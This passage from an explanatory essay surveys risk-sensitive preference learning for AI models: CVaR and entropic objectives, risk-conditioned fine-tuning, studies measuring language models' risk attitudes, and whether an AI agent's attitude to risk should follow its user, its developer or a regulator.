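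"Preference Learning Along Multiple Criteria" proposes asking people to compare options on each criterion separately, then looking for a mixture of options that comes as close as possible to a set of acceptable results. With two criteria, for example, an acceptable result might be winning at least 40% of comparisons on each. In the paper's driving study, people preferred the resulting mixture to the von Neumann winner. Designers still have to decide which results are acceptable.

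### Training on the worst results

CVaR depends on how bad errors are, so a ranking is not enough to calculate it. Over the worst 60% of responses, policy 2 averages 0.83, so it beats policy 1 when B scores 0.80. If we replace every score with its square root, B rises to 0.89 and policy 1 wins. The scale is irrelevant here only under extreme caution. The worst 10% of policy 2's responses are all harmful errors, so at that level policy 1 wins wherever B lies between C and A.

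Standard training can't maximise CVaR directly because it gives each response a fixed score, whereas whether a response belongs to the worst 20% depends on the rest of the policy. Researchers get around this with the formula

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\max_{\eta}\Big\{\eta-\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\eta-r)_+\big]\Big\},$$

where $r$ is a response's score, $\eta$ is a threshold, and $(\eta-r)_+$ is how far the score falls below the threshold, or 0 if it doesn't. Once we fix $\eta$, each response has an adjusted score and we can average as usual. With $\alpha=0.2$ and $\eta=1$, A keeps its score of 1 and C drops to −4, so policy 2 averages 0.5. The algorithm alternates between improving the policy and updating the threshold.

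Early work on learning from comparisons mostly maximised average reward. Zhao, Aguilar Escamill and colleagues (2024), in *RA-PbRL*, developed an algorithm for agents that receive a single reward for a whole episode. It can optimise either a *static* objective, which depends on the distribution of total reward, or a *nested* one, which applies the same caution at every step. The two can value the same task very differently. Suppose a task has two steps, each worth 1 point and each failing independently 10% of the time. A static objective that averages the worst 10% of episodes values the task at 0.9. A nested objective at the same level values it at 0, because the worst 10% of outcomes at each step are all failures.

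The algorithm's *regret*, its total shortfall compared with the best policy, provably grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average shortfall per episode tends to zero. This guarantee is relative to the objective the designer chose. It doesn't show whether the people who gave the comparisons would prefer the static objective, the nested one or neither.

Chaudhary and colleagues introduced risk-averse RLHF for language models in 2024. It maximises the average score of the worst share $\alpha$ of responses to each prompt, after subtracting the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model, and then averages over prompts. Averaging over prompts limits the protection this gives. Suppose a chatbot receives 100 equally likely prompts. It gives the same good answer every time to each of 99 prompts, and the same dangerous answer every time to the hundredth. Because responses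 to a given prompt never vary, the objective equals the expected score at every $\alpha$, leaving the penalty aside. A user who doesn't know which question she will need to ask still faces a 1% risk of the dangerous answer, and the objective is neutral about that risk.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, argue that no single $\alpha$ is likely to suit every user and application, so they train one model for a range of values of $\alpha$. For each training prompt, the algorithm draws a value at random, and a small network converts it into a mixture of several sets of adjustments to the model's parameters. After training, the user can choose any value in the range. In tests with models of up to 8 billion parameters, the combined model performed about as well as separate models trained for individual values. Adjusting the parameters also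 controlled risk more reliably than stating the value in the prompt.

This makes the choice easy to change but doesn't help anyone make it. Few users know whether they care about the worst 10% or the worst 30% of responses. Asking them about a single gamble could suggest a level. For instance, someone who rates B at 0.80 and is indifferent between B and a gamble with a 95% chance of A and a 5% chance of C acts as if $\alpha=0.25$.

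Being more cautious also makes bad data more costly. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, study an agent that receives one comparison per episode, while an adversary can flip up to $F$ of the labels. Over $K$ episodes, they bound its regret by a quantity of order

$$\frac{d}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{K}{\alpha}}+\frac{dF}{\kappa\alpha},$$

ignoring logarithms and smaller terms. Here $d$ is the number of features that determine the reward, and $\kappa$ is the least that a small difference in reward can affect raters' choices. If a developer lowers $\alpha$ from 1 to 0.1, the first term grows about threefold and the second grows tenfold, because CVaR can give one bad trajectory ten times as much weight. To limit the damage, the algorithm gives less weight to comparisons about which it has little other evidence. In simulations of four kinds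 of attack, this consistently reduced regret.

Ni and Lai assume that the reward is linear in known features and that raters' errors follow a known formula, so their scale depends on the same kind of assumption as the scale in standard training. Their method takes $\alpha$ as an input.

Other methods have different dials. *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees* (2026) combines the average and CVaR for models that generate data by removing noise step by step. A weight $\lambda$ controls how much CVaR counts, and the method leaves the pretrained model unchanged and steers its sampling. Another option is the *entropic* objective

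$$\frac1\beta\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta r}\big],$$

which, as *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026) notes, encourages risk-seeking when $\beta$ is positive. Suppose C, B and A have their Bradley–Terry scores of 0, 3.89 and 4.89. With $\beta=1$, policy 2 is worth 4.79 and beats policy 1, which is worth 3.89. With $\beta=-1$, policy 2 is worth only 2.24 and loses.

None of these methods learns its level of caution from people's choices. Comparisons determine the scores, and then a designer or user sets $\alpha$, $\lambda$ or $\beta$. Developers can therefore build many attitudes to risk into training, but these methods provide no evidence that any particular attitude is right.

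### Other things that researchers call risk

Some methods described as risk-averse guard against something other than a mixture of good and bad outcomes. *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) aims to stop a model from drifting too far from its reference model as it generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Like direct preference optimisation, the method uses the gap in implicit reward between the chosen and rejected responses, but it subtracts a term that depends on how far the trained model departs from the reference model at each token. A risk measure with an adjustable parameter can give extra weight to the largest departures.

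On three standard datasets, this gave a better balance between following preferences and staying close to the reference model. But a policy can stay close to the reference model and still be harmful. If the reference model often gives dangerous advice, a policy has to drift from it to stop giving that advice.

A reward model can also be wrong about responses that raters have rarely compared. *A Distributional Approach to Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment Using Offline Demonstrations* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two routes through a maze. The short route usually wins its comparisons, but trajectories along it vary so much that raters have seen each one only a few times. The paper's method therefore learns a distribution of possible rewards for each trajectory, with a wider spread where there are fewer comparisons, and uses CVaR to penalise the spread. The trained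 agent takes the longer route, whose value is more certain. In robot control tasks, the method outperformed other methods, especially in the worst cases.

This kind of caution comes from missing data. If raters compared the short route a million times, the spread would shrink and the agent would have no reason to avoid the route. More data wouldn't reduce Ann's caution about medical advice, because she already knows exactly how bad the mistake is and how often it happens. A developer may want both kinds of caution, but they need separate settings. Otherwise, collecting more labels could make the chatbot less cautious even though nobody's attitude to risk has changed.

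### The attitudes that trained models show

A developer who writes an attitude to risk into the objective also needs to check that the trained model acts on it. Several recent studies measure the risk attitudes of existing models, most of which had no explicit risk setting.

Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, gave small open models randomly generated choices between two lotteries and fitted many kinds of utility function to their answers. The best function predicted about 70% of choices for Llama-3.1-8B, a model without further training, and 94% for the version trained to follow instructions. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 75% and 83%. A version of Llama trained for reasoning was the least predictable, at 60%. Training to follow instructions therefore seems to make choices more coherent, but other kinds of training may not. On a standard financial risk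 questionnaire, the instruction-trained versions were only slightly more cautious than the originals.

They also tried to give models a particular attitude to risk, using choices generated from a target utility function. Further training on these choices worked better than prompts or examples in the prompt. Prompts moved models in the right direction but by unpredictable amounts, and examples gave unstable results. They suggest that the target should ideally come from a survey of the people or company using the model. This would bring human data back into the choice of attitude, but it would require the kinds of questions about gambles that raters find difficult.

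Training on lotteries is useful only if it also changes how models handle other risks. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026) compared six models and 100 people on steering a drone, prioritising patients and investing money. Each model first stated how dangerous the situation was and then chose how boldly to act. Comparing the two answers helps to separate caution from pessimism, the two explanations for rejecting the cliff road, although the same danger rating could reflect different estimates of danger in different models.

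Five of the six models ranked in the same order of boldness on all three tasks. The exception, Grok 4, was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious with patients and money. With Grok 4 included, the order on the drone task correlated only weakly and non-significantly with the order on the other two. The perfect agreement among the other five is suggestive, but the sample is small and the researchers excluded Grok 4 after seeing its results.

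Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026), in *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, ran a much larger test. They gave 54 models and hundreds of people surveys about risky activities, choices between lotteries, and real dilemmas that people had written, such as whether to pay for training in a new career. After removing subjects whose answers were too unreliable, they had 29 models and 547 people. They then checked whether surveys and lotteries predicted how subjects handled the dilemmas:

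| | Predicts how risky the advice they prefer is | Predicts how risky the advice they write is |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys, people | Yes | No |
| Lotteries, people | No | No |
| Surveys, models | Yes | Yes |
| Lotteries, models | No | No |

On average, models were slightly more cautious than people and varied less, as Sun and colleagues also found. Many models treated lotteries with small prizes as mathematics problems and picked the option with the higher average payment. Raising the prizes to \$1,000 or more revealed differences between models, but those differences still didn't predict the models' advice. Most of Anthropic's models, for example, were relatively bold on the survey and relatively cautious in lotteries with large prizes.

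These results are a problem for using lotteries to set a chatbot's attitude to risk, because a model could learn to refuse risky bets and still recommend risky careers. People's choices between lotteries also didn't predict which advice they preferred, so gambles may be a poor way to measure what users want. However, those lotteries had prizes of only \$10, and a career change involves much larger stakes. Gambles between actual chatbot responses might predict users' preferences better.

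### Whose attitude to use

Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two ways to think about an AI agent that acts for somebody. A *proxy* represents its user and should copy her attitude to risk. An *off-the-shelf tool* is a means to good results, so its developer should set or heavily limit its attitude to risk.

They argue that agents should match users' attitudes to risk because an agent can know a user's goals and beliefs and still choose badly for her. Kate, the cautious diner, wouldn't approve of an assistant that gambled on the fashionable restaurant for her. Users are also unlikely to trust agents that keep taking risks the users would refuse. Human assistants adapt to their clients in this way, although lawyers also have to follow the standards of their profession.

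Current chatbots' advice seems to depend more on the model than on the user's attitude to risk. Fish and colleagues found that a model's survey score predicted how often it recommended the riskier option, but the user's survey score had no detectable effect. However, the models saw only the user's dilemma, which may not have revealed how cautious the user was.

The argument for matching the user's attitude to risk is strongest when the user bears the consequences and understands them. Someone who asks about her own savings can reasonably want bolder advice than her neighbour wants. The argument is much weaker for a self-driving car, because passengers, other drivers and pedestrians also bear the risk, and the car can't match all their attitudes if they differ. Clatterbuck and colleagues warn that agents that copy reckless users could cause serious harm and leave nobody clearly responsible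 for it. They add that developers have their own legal and moral reasons to limit such behaviour.

Another reason for a common standard applies even if no users are reckless. *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (2022), by the philosopher Johanna Thoma, addresses the question of whom an artificial agent represents, which she calls the "moral proxy problem". An earlier LSE article, *How should artificial agents make risky choices on our behalf* (2021), gives self-driving cars as an example. A single owner has to take other cars' behaviour as given, but a regulator can ask which driving styles would be safest for everyone together.

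The two perspectives can conflict even when users don't affect each other. Suppose 1,000 people each ask one question, and all of them value B at 0.80 and weight probabilities like the rater who valued a 90% chance of A at 0.71. Each prefers policy 1. Policy 2 would produce about 900 correct answers and 100 harmful errors. If the errors are independent, their number will almost certainly be between 70 and 130, so the developer faces little uncertainty about the total. The utilities add up to about 900 for policy 2 and 800 for policy 1. A developer who maximises the total would therefore choose policy 2, even though every user prefers policy 1.

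Regulators can't avoid the problem by copying how people usually behave. People tend to have inconsistent attitudes to small and large gambles, as the abstract of Thoma's Global Priorities Institute seminar, *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, notes. This inconsistency violates expected utility theory, but the theory doesn't identify which attitude should change. A regulator who starts from people's caution about single choices could require much more cautious machines than one who starts from people's attitudes to the combined results of those choices.

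As a compromise, developers or regulators could set a range and let users choose within it. Liu and colleagues' method already works this way, since the model accepts only the levels of $\alpha$ that its developers trained it for. The range could be wide for financial advice that affects only the user and narrow for a car on a public road. Somebody would still have to set the limits of the range, and the people exposed to the risk may not be the machine's users.
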